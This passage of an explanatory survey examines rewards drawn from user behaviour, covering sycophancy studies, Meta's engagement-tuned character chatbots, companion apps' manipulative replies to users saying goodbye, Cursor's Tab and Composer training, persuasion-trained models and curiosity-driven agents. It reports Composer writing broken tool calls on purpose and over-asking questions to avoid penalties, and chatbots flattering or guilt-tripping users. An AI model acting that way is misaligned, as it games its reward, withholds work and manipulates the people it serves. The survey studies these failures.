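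Replacing human judges with AI does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained with instructions emphasising these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for one trained with instructions emphasising their opposites. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

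### What sycophantic answers do to people who like them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people approve of answers that affect them badly. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. On Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

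The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants read about a conflict and imagined being the person at fault.

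Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Training on these ratings would have moved a model towards the answers that made people less willing to make amends. Neither a warmer or more neutral tone nor being told that the advice came from an AI significantly changed how participants judged the conflict.

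The study compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. It measured intentions just after a single exchange, not what happened to the relationships. Some participants in the live conversations may also have been right that the other person was at fault. Sycophancy does not change every kind of decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatbots built to be more sycophantic than usual did not polarise participants' choices.

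### How this differs from the failure in feeds

A thumbs-up reward distinguishes delight from fury, unlike a feed that rewards replies. Better detection of anger would therefore not have stopped participants in the *Science* study from rewarding the answers that endorsed them, because their approval was sincere. But what people approve of in the moment can differ from what they would endorse on reflection, or from what makes their lives go better.

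Users may also approve of an answer that makes them feel worse. For example, someone may press thumbs-up when ChatGPT makes them angrier at a colleague, then leave the conversation more upset than before.

Asking users again later would fix some of these cases. Someone whose restaurant booking was made up would withdraw their approval on arrival, and the chef might withdraw theirs the next morning. Participants in the *Science* study might never change their minds, because the endorsing answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

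Language models can also tailor a response more closely than a feed can. A feed has to find an existing post that the user will react to, while a model that remembers the user can write the answer they are most likely to approve of.

### Measuring sycophancy in late 2026

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through the stages of training, uses three benchmarks to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it mirrors a user's opinion, and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image.

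Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, with messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement was between 0.18% and 47.88%, depending on the model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that every model tested gave more reasons for a user's position than against it, and that sycophancy had not changed significantly since 2024.

Some of the benchmarks count good behaviour as bad. *FIGS* (2026) re-examined 40 answers flagged by SycEval, a test of whether models back down when challenged, and judged 9 of them to be valid corrections. It also criticises ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy, for penalising appropriate warmth, which means a model could improve its score by becoming colder. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points to evidence that scores change substantially depending on whether the user asks a question or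 makes an assertion, and to concerns that researchers seldom check automated judges against human opinion.

How easily a model is swayed also varies by question, which an average doesn't show. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared questions that a model answers consistently with questions on which its answers are evenly split. Across ten models, a fairly confident opinion from the user shifted answers about 40 percentage points more on the split questions. This resembles the finding that training amplifies sycophancy most when the original model is unsure. The user's opinion did not shift the answers of Anthropic's Opus 5 on either kind of question, but it shifted those of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points even on questions that Sonnet 5 normally answered consistently.

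Most tests also leave out what a deployed assistant may know about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

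## Chatbots and agents rewarded for continued use or acceptance

Few people rate a chatbot's responses with hearts or thumbs, but every user either sends another message or doesn't, so continued use gives developers far more data. However, like a reply on X, another message can be positive or negative, and counting it doesn't show which. For software that does work on a user's behalf, the nearest equivalent is whether the user accepts the work, where acceptance is a positive signal and rejection a negative one.

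### Meta's character chatbots

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind these characters through 15 versions, starting from Llama 3.1, to increase engagement. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight came after it, the last in April 2025.

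Meta couldn't train a model directly on how much people would use it, so it trained reward models as stand-ins. The main one learned from annotators who compared pairs of answers and chose the more engaging. Others learned to predict what users would do after an answer, such as leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. One, p(continue), predicts whether the user will send another message within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues reason that a further message indicates engaging and satisfactory content, but users also write back when they are exasperated.

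Meta tested each new version on users for seven days, typically giving the new version and the old one 10% of traffic each. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user engaged. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once. Like average session length, depth can rise because light users leave. Suppose 50 light users send 4 messages each and 50 heavy users send 20 each, for an average of 12. If half the light users stay away all week, breadth falls but the average number of messages rises to 14.7, although nobody has sent more.

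Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. If the average user had been chatting on two days out of seven, an 8.8% gain would raise that to about 2.2 days.

Users probably wanted some of the changes behind these gains. The share of test answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Refusals of harmless requests in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. Version 10 began to send pictures that users hadn't asked for, which, together with other improvements, raised breadth by 2.1%.

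Version 12 was the exception. Breadth barely moved (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Yet in users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than the 50–65% of successful versions. On internal test conversations, the win rate was 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model overrated. Emoji use had also surged. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

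Nie and colleagues give four reasons for not training the model directly on predicted user behaviour:

- Users often left no thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good-nights, so the predictor favoured flattery. The researchers compare this with the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update.
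- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could therefore do well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer.
- Predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, which the latest answer could not have caused.

None of these has to do with whether a further message reflects a good or a bad experience. In fact, Meta kept p(continue), along with the thumbs-up predictor, because both were reliable and agreed closely with the annotators' reward model in a small study. That agreement suggests people usually write back to answers that annotators find engaging. It is only weak evidence that the answers helped users, because the annotators were also judging engagement.

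Meta used the two predictors only to help choose training examples. A model wrote several answers to a real prompt, the reward models ranked them, and the best answer went into the next version's training data if it scored highly enough. This limits the damage from a bad predictor, because keeping the best of k answers can multiply the share of any kind of answer by at most k. If 1% of answers are gushing and they always score highest, keeping the best of eight raises their share to about 8%. But the limit applies to each round separately. If the next version reproduced that share and Meta repeated the selection, gushing answers would make up 47% of the examples.

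Nie and colleagues write that the characters serve entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they report no measure of users' well-being. A 19.4% gain in depth could mean that people found the characters better company or that they found it harder to stop. Trials of chatbot use and loneliness are better suited to distinguishing between these explanations.

### Replies to users who say goodbye

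*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot, respond when a user tries to leave.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two people coded each reply. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no manipulative replies.

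The five companies earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so longer use benefits them. But De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies resulted from training for engagement, developers' instructions or something else.

In an experiment to measure how manipulative replies affect people, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

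| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A plea not to leave, because the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
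| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The hint drew almost 16 times as many messages as the neutral farewell, but the ratio is that large mainly because so few people answered the neutral one. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

Participants then rated how they had felt on reading the reply. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the effect of the hint. Anger accounted for part of the extra messages under all five tactics but not for the extra time, which is consistent with people sending short, irritated answers. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for any of the effect. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. This resembles Berridge's distinction between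 wanting and liking, since people wanted to know what came next without expecting to enjoy it more. Because participants gave their ratings after the conversation ended, the evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence that the tactics worked.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply, all of which count as continued under Meta's definition. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Others objected, including one who wrote, "Sorry that's a little creepy".

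To see whether such replies might drive users away, De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 other people one of the exchanges and asked whether they would consider quitting. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea and 74 after the arm-grabbing. After the hint it was 43, not significantly different from neutral, although people recognised the hint as more manipulative. If people act as they predicted, the hint, which held users longest, would do no visible harm to retention. But they were reacting to a single imagined exchange, and users might lose patience after months of such hints.

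### Rewarding accepted work

A programmer can keep or discard the code an AI assistant writes, and the assistant's developer can train it on those choices. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this with its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

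0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is above zero only when p, the probability of acceptance, is more than 0.25, so the model maximizes its reward by making a suggestion in those cases and otherwise staying silent. The same construction works for any threshold t. If the reward is 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, the expected reward is p − t.

Without the penalty, the expected reward would be 0.75p, which is never negative, so the model would never gain by withholding a suggestion. Suppose the model has 100 possible suggestions, 60 with a 50% chance of acceptance and 40 with a 10% chance. Showing all of them yields, on average, 34 acceptances and 66 rejections, for a total reward of 9. Showing only the better 60 yields 30 of each, for a total of 15. The programmer loses four useful suggestions and avoids 36 useless ones.

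Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends on the size of a suggestion, among other things. Training also needs users' responses to the current version of the model, so the company sends them a new version every few hours. According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the resulting model, released in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got about as much help with fewer interruptions.

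Acceptance data can provide both positive and negative feedback, but developers must decide what counts as a rejection. In an open-source version of this training, RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule counts a good suggestion as rejected if the user spends eleven seconds reading it. Like a thumbs-up, an acceptance records only momentary approval, so an accepted suggestion with a hidden bug earns the same reward as a correct one.

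### Gaps in the reward for Cursor's coding agent

Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Counting dissatisfied messages separately distinguishes good follow-ups from bad ones, which p(continue) does not do.

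Composer also learned during training to avoid penalties by writing broken tool calls. A tool call is the fixed-format text the agent has to write to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so broken calls were never penalized. Failed attempts at a task were penalized, which made further attempts less likely. As a result, Composer began to write broken calls on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

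Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that Composer never gained an incentive to ask fewer of them. Cursor noticed that the rate of editing was falling and changed the reward, without which the rate would have dropped steeply. It hasn't published the new formula.

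The Tab example shows one way to correct such an incentive. If declining to act carries a small penalty c instead of none, acting is better whenever p − 0.25 > −c. With c = 0.1, the threshold for p falls from 25% to 15%. Too large a penalty would bring back the unwanted edits.

AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) stresses that Composer learned these tricks in production, with real users, whereas most known cases come from simulations. In both tricks, Composer learned to take an action for which the system recorded no bad response. Neither depended on anger being counted as approval.

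Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because people with work to do notice when an agent fails them. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet, because programmers who notice when an agent won't edit may still miss a subtle error in code they accept. The simulated users in the study by Williams and colleagues approved of invented bookings because they also missed the error.

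Agents can exploit gaps in automatic tests of whether code works, just as they can in users' judgments of whether they want it. To train Composer 2.5, a later agent, Cursor deleted features from working software and rewarded the agent for restoring them so that the tests passed. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the agent once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another case it decompiled a program to reconstruct part of it.

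### Training to win an audience

People who read an advertisement or a news post often can't check its claims the way programmers can run the code they accept, so a system rewarded for persuading readers may also be rewarded for making false claims.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, under instructions to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people, who each chose the message they preferred. The researchers trained the models to write the messages that the majority chose. In one variant, "text feedback", the models also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the two messages.

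Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained model would win 50% of the time against itself.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with misrepresentation or disinformation, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
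| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80. In the sales task, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned the material. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in both models.

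However, disinformation in Llama's posts fell, even though the audience preferred them to the untrained model's posts. A model therefore doesn't always need more disinformation to win an audience, at least when its initial rate is high.

The paper's best-known figures, given in its abstract as a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods. The first figure is actually a 6.3 percentage-point increase in win rate, not an increase in sales. With the method that produced this gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

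The audience saw only the two messages, not the source material, so its votes could not directly reward accuracy. The votes were not valence-blind, however, because the audience preferred the winning message. People who can look up a product or read other news would catch some false claims, and a seller who wants repeat customers has a reason to avoid making them.

In El and Zou's test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports the finding that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people preferred the false ones. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article about the experiment, calls the small simulated audience, which included a character from the film *Galaxy Quest*, a significant limitation. Training models on randomly chosen messages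 could show how much of the rise in falsehood comes from further training itself and how much from the audience's choices.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

A reward can fail to distinguish good responses from bad ones even when no person is responding. Researchers sometimes place a learning agent in a maze or video game where rewards are so rare that the agent never finds one by chance and has nothing to learn from. A curiosity reward encourages the agent to explore by rewarding it when it observes something surprising.

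The agent has a second model that predicts what it will observe after each action. Its reward is the squared size of the error:

curiosity reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖².

Squaring removes the direction of the error, much as taking |v| removes the sign of an item's value. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the surprise helps or hurts the agent.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments with surprise as their only reward. The agents scored better than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the prediction model represented the screen, and worse than random play in a few. One agent found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents even learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues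 suggest that curiosity works in games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. Surprises in such games are mostly good, so an agent loses little by ignoring whether a surprise is good or bad.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails when learning can't reduce the error. Suppose an agent watches a coin land on 0 or 1 at random. Its best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25, however many times it watches. Walking down an unfamiliar corridor may bring a larger reward at first, but that reward shrinks as the agent learns what is there, so an agent that maximises this reward will eventually watch the coin instead.

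Burda and colleagues tested a version of this, known as the noisy-television problem, in a nine-room maze. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking.

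The problem is much older than these experiments. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and the same year proposed rewarding only errors that shrink over time. Later researchers tried to make agents ignore anything they couldn't affect, but that fails if the agent holds the television's remote control. The 2021 paper instead estimates how much of the error is irreducible noise and discounts that part. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests using the error as a "potential", so that the agent gains reward when its error rises and loses reward when the error falls. The agent is then rewarded once for turning to the television but gets almost nothing for continuing to watch.

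Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to the idea of paying for progress. Their reward is

learning-progress reward = expected log error before the last update − log error now.

A separate network estimates the first term. If an update halves the error in the corridor, the agent receives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. The error for the coin is the same before and after an update, so watching it gives no reward on average. In tests with added noise, agents using this method explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than those using earlier methods. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem, partly because many remedies need a lot of data before they can separate noise from novelty. Learning progress also rewards useless knowledge as much as useful knowledge, so when the agent has a task, the method adds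 this reward to the one for the task.

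## Inferring from behaviour whether a response was good or bad

A count of replies doesn't show how many came from pleased readers and how many from angry ones. To work that out from behaviour, a platform needs a second observation that differs between the two groups, such as whether the person goes on to mute the author. Suppose a share a of pleased repliers do so and a share b of angry repliers, and let g be the unknown share of replies that were pleased. The overall muting rate is then

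s = g·a + (1 − g)·b, which gives g = (b − s)/(b − a).

If 1% of pleased repliers and 5% of angry ones mute the author, and 2% of all repliers do, then three quarters of the repliers were pleased.

The calculation fails if a = b, because muting then carries no information about the replies. The platform also needs some way to know a and b. If it swapped them, it would infer from the same 2% that three quarters of the replies were angry. A platform can use behavioural data to sort responses into groups, but it needs an outside assumption to tell which group is good. X's boost for friends' posts relies on the assumption that people are kinder to friends. Other methods rely on different assumptions, which cause most of their weaknesses.

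### Hides, mutes and dislikes

The most obvious second observation is whether someone presses a button that people use only when something displeases them. Suppose 10% of the posts in a feed displease the person who sees them, and people press "not interested" on 1% of those posts and, by mistake, on 0.01% of the others. When someone presses the button, the chance that the post displeased them rises from 10% to 92%. When they don't, it falls only to 9.9%.

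A press is therefore strong evidence, but presses are rare. A post that 1,000 people see would draw about one press, and a post that displeased twice as many people would draw about two, which is too small a difference to detect. So a recommender has to train a model that pools presses across similar posts and similar people.

Clicks are more plentiful but less reliable. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (2022), a workshop paper, cites laboratory studies of news reading and Spotify listening in which people disliked half of what they had clicked on. A later paper by the same team, *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022), uses millions of logged interactions from an image recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people. A policy trained only on clicks drew 31% more dislikes than the baseline,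 while a policy that also learned from dislikes drew 8% fewer. The second policy also drew slightly more clicks.

The paper describes the baseline as click-trained too, which is hard to reconcile with the click-trained policy's own scores. The gap between the two policies is more informative than either figure, and it implies that the policy that learned from dislikes received about 30% fewer of them.

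People also differ in how readily they complain. Maghakian and colleagues cite research finding that men are more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube. A fixed penalty for each dislike, like the negative weights in X's formula, gives more influence to people who press the button often.

### Interaction-grounded learning

Interaction-grounded learning aims to infer what each person's responses mean instead of fixing their meaning in advance. The learner is given the user's identity, chooses an item and observes the response, which might be a click, a like, a skip or no action. It never observes the reward r. In the version by Maghakian and colleagues, r is 1 if the user is satisfied, 0 if indifferent and −1 if dissatisfied.

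The method makes four main assumptions:

- A given user expresses satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction in the same way whatever the item, although different users may do so differently.
- If the system chose items at random, the user would be indifferent more than half the time.
- Each response from a given user reveals one state, so the same person never skips some items out of boredom and others out of dislike.
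- At least one response, such as a dislike, never comes from a satisfied user and sometimes comes from a dissatisfied one.

The learner's main tool is a model that predicts which item the system showed, given the user and their response. Suppose the system picks at random from ten items, so each has a 10% chance. The user loves one item, hates another and ignores the other eight. If the user does nothing, the item must be one of those eight, and the chance for each rises only to 12.5%. If the user presses like, the item must be the one they love, so its chance rises to 100%.

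In general, a neutral response can at most double an item's probability. This follows from Bayes' rule:

P(item | neutral) = P(neutral | item) × P(item) / P(neutral) ≤ 2 × P(item),

because P(neutral | item) is at most 1 and P(neutral) is more than ½. A response that more than doubles the probability can't be neutral. Rarity alone is not enough. If a user occasionally clicks by accident on all kinds of items, the click doesn't help to predict which item it was, and the learner treats it as neutral.

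The training then repeats these steps:

1. Show the user an item and record the response.
2. Estimate how probable that item is, given the user and the response.
3. If the estimate is no more than twice the item's original probability, set the reward to 0.
4. Otherwise, set the reward to −1/α if the response was a definite negative and to 1 if it was not. Here α is the share of bad experiences that the developer expects to produce a definite negative.
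5. Update the recommender with this reward, and update the backwards model with the new example.

A working recommender doesn't choose items at random, so the method imitates a random choice by giving more weight to items the recommender seldom shows.

Step 4 determines whether the reward is positive or negative. Suppose the user presses dislike on a hated item 20% of the time and skips it otherwise, and the developer sets α = 0.2. Each dislike earns −5 and each skip earns 1, so the item averages 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, and the recommender learns to avoid it. But the developer has to guess α. If this user pressed dislike only 10% of the time, the average would be 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, and the formula would reward showing an item the user hates. With α = 0.2, the average is positive for any user who presses dislike on fewer than one in six hated items. In the simulations by Maghakian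 and colleagues, rarer dislikes slowed learning but did not prevent it.

An earlier version of the method had only two states, so it treated every non-neutral response as good. In simulations it swung between pleasing users and displeasing them. The next table compares both versions with the image recommender's existing reward, which engineers had tuned by hand. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

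| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | +0.5% (−7.4 to +9.1) | −5.1% (−8.6 to −1.2) | +33.7% (+14.1 to +55.7) |
| Three states | +6.7% (−0.1 to +15.2) | +2.9% (−1.5 to +5.4) | +7.2% (−24.9 to +27.4) |

The two-state version was clearly worse than the hand-tuned reward. The three-state version was about as good, although the paper's discussion calls it better. Matching the hand-tuned reward is still useful because engineers had tuned it on ten times as much data, according to the workshop paper. The range for dislikes is too wide to show whether the three-state version displeased more people or fewer.

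The evidence on different groups of users comes from a simulation. Maghakian and colleagues took posts from the Facebook pages of five American news outlets in 2016 and treated each outlet's readers as a group with its own habits. They compared the three-state method, with the angry emoji as its definite negative, with two rewards modelled on Facebook's. A reward for emoji reactions maximised dissatisfaction among readers of CBS News and CNN, who used many of the emoji to express displeasure. A reward for comments worked well for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC News, Fox News and the *New York Times*. The three-state method did about equally well for all five groups.

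However, the researchers estimated which posts readers enjoyed partly from the same reaction counts, so the simulation shows that the method can adapt to different habits, not that it correctly inferred real people's feelings. It is also questionable to treat the angry emoji as definitely negative. A reader may press it under a report of corruption because they are angry at the officials but glad of the report, and under a misleading post because they are angry at the post itself. This breaks the assumption that a user's responses mean the same thing for every item. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can depend on content, and say the problem has no workable solution if that dependence can take any form.

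*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gives the first algorithms for user-specific feedback with a guarantee that, under the paper's assumptions, the learner's average shortfall compared with the best available policy shrinks towards zero over time.

### When people come back

The length of a session doesn't show whether people valued it or had trouble stopping, as the model by Kleinberg and colleagues made clear. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) look at the times between sessions instead. They assume that a useful session keeps bringing a person back for a long time, while the effect of one that was only hard to stop fades quickly.

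Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, much as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. The rate at which a person opens the app at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ [mᵢ·β₁·e^(−β₁(t − tᵢ)) + uᵢ·β₂·e^(−β₂(t − tᵢ))].

μ is the person's base rate of visits, and the sum covers all past visits, at times tᵢ. Visit i directly triggers an average of mᵢ further visits through impulse and uᵢ through utility. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁ and the utility effect at the slower rate β₂. The model calculates mᵢ and uᵢ from what the person saw during the visit and from two descriptions of their tastes, one for what they respond to on impulse and one for what they value. Both mᵢ and uᵢ are at most 0.5, so that visits don't multiply without limit.

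Suppose a gripping session has m = 0.4 and u = 0.1, and a useful one has m = 0.1 and u = 0.4. Each triggers an average of 0.5 further visits, so a platform that only counted returns would rate them equally. But with β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day, the returns come at different times.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after the gripping session | Extra visits per day after the useful session |
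|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data of this kind will reveal both descriptions of a person's tastes, under certain conditions. The fading rates must differ, because if β₁ = β₂ the two terms merge and the data reveal only the sum m + u. The content must also vary enough between sessions to separate the effect of each feature, as in an ordinary regression. Finally, the choice of content can't depend on when the person visited before. Real feeds often violate this condition, for instance by saving the week's most popular posts for someone who has been away.

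The model separates a fast effect from a slow one, but calling the slow effect "utility" is an assumption that habit can violate. If someone checks an app every morning for months without getting much from it, the model will tend to attribute those visits to utility or to the base rate, μ. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave long-term addictive use out of the model. The model also can't represent an evening so unpleasant that the person stays away for a week, because no session can push the rate of visits below μ.

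They tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model. It recovered the simulated tastes, and ranking by the estimated utility gave users the highest utility possible in the set-up. Ranking by engagement, which they represented as the sum of the two tastes, gave close to half that utility even when the tastes conflicted only slightly.

The amount of data needed is a practical obstacle. One experiment used 1,024 runs of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave alike, but this could hide the differences between users that the method is meant to find. A company could also misuse the model to work out how to increase daily visits by making sessions more moreish.

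### Correcting for people who don't react

Meta's reward model for hearts treated a missing heart as a failure, even when the user was satisfied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called ImplicitRM. Its main example is copying a chatbot's answer. Users copy an answer only if they approve of it and are inclined to act, so there are three possible explanations when they don't copy it: they approved but weren't inclined to act, they disapproved but would have acted on a better answer, or they neither approved nor were inclined to act.

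ImplicitRM trains two predictors side by side. One estimates y, the chance that the user approves, and the other estimates k, the chance that they are inclined to act. For an answer that nobody copied, the chance that the user approved anyway is

w = y(1 − k)/(1 − yk).

If the user did copy the answer, w = 1. The reward model then learns by minimising

−[w·log y + (1 − w)·log(1 − y)],

so an uncopied answer counts as partly approved instead of as a failure. A matching formula trains the predictor of k.

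Suppose y = 0.8. In casual conversation, where users rarely copy anything, k might be 0.01, and the chance that the user approved of an uncopied answer is still 80%. For a factual question, where users usually copy good answers, k might be 0.9, and the chance drops to 29%. The lack of a copy is therefore much stronger evidence against the factual answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets that contained ratings. They split the ratings into good and bad, simulated which good answers would get a reaction, and hid the rest. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

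| Dataset | Silence counted as failure | Best competing correction | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Most of the improvement comes from not counting silence as failure, and several older methods don't count it as failure either. The gains carried over to training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the simple reward model gave safe answers to 84% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. The figure was 93% with ImplicitRM and 91% with the best alternative.

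These tests were easier than real product conditions in two ways. First, the simulated chance of a reaction depended on whether the answer was good but not on the kind of question, so the tests left out the contrast between factual questions and casual conversation that motivates the method. Second, the lowest reaction rate Wang and colleagues tried was 10% of good answers, while Meta's users left hearts on about 0.1% of all messages.

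Another problem is that the estimator's formulas treat y and k symmetrically, and the data show only how often both hold. If users copy a type of answer 8% of the time, perhaps 80% approve and 10% of those act, or perhaps 10% approve and 80% of those act. The reactions fit both explanations equally well. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities, such as w, are correct.

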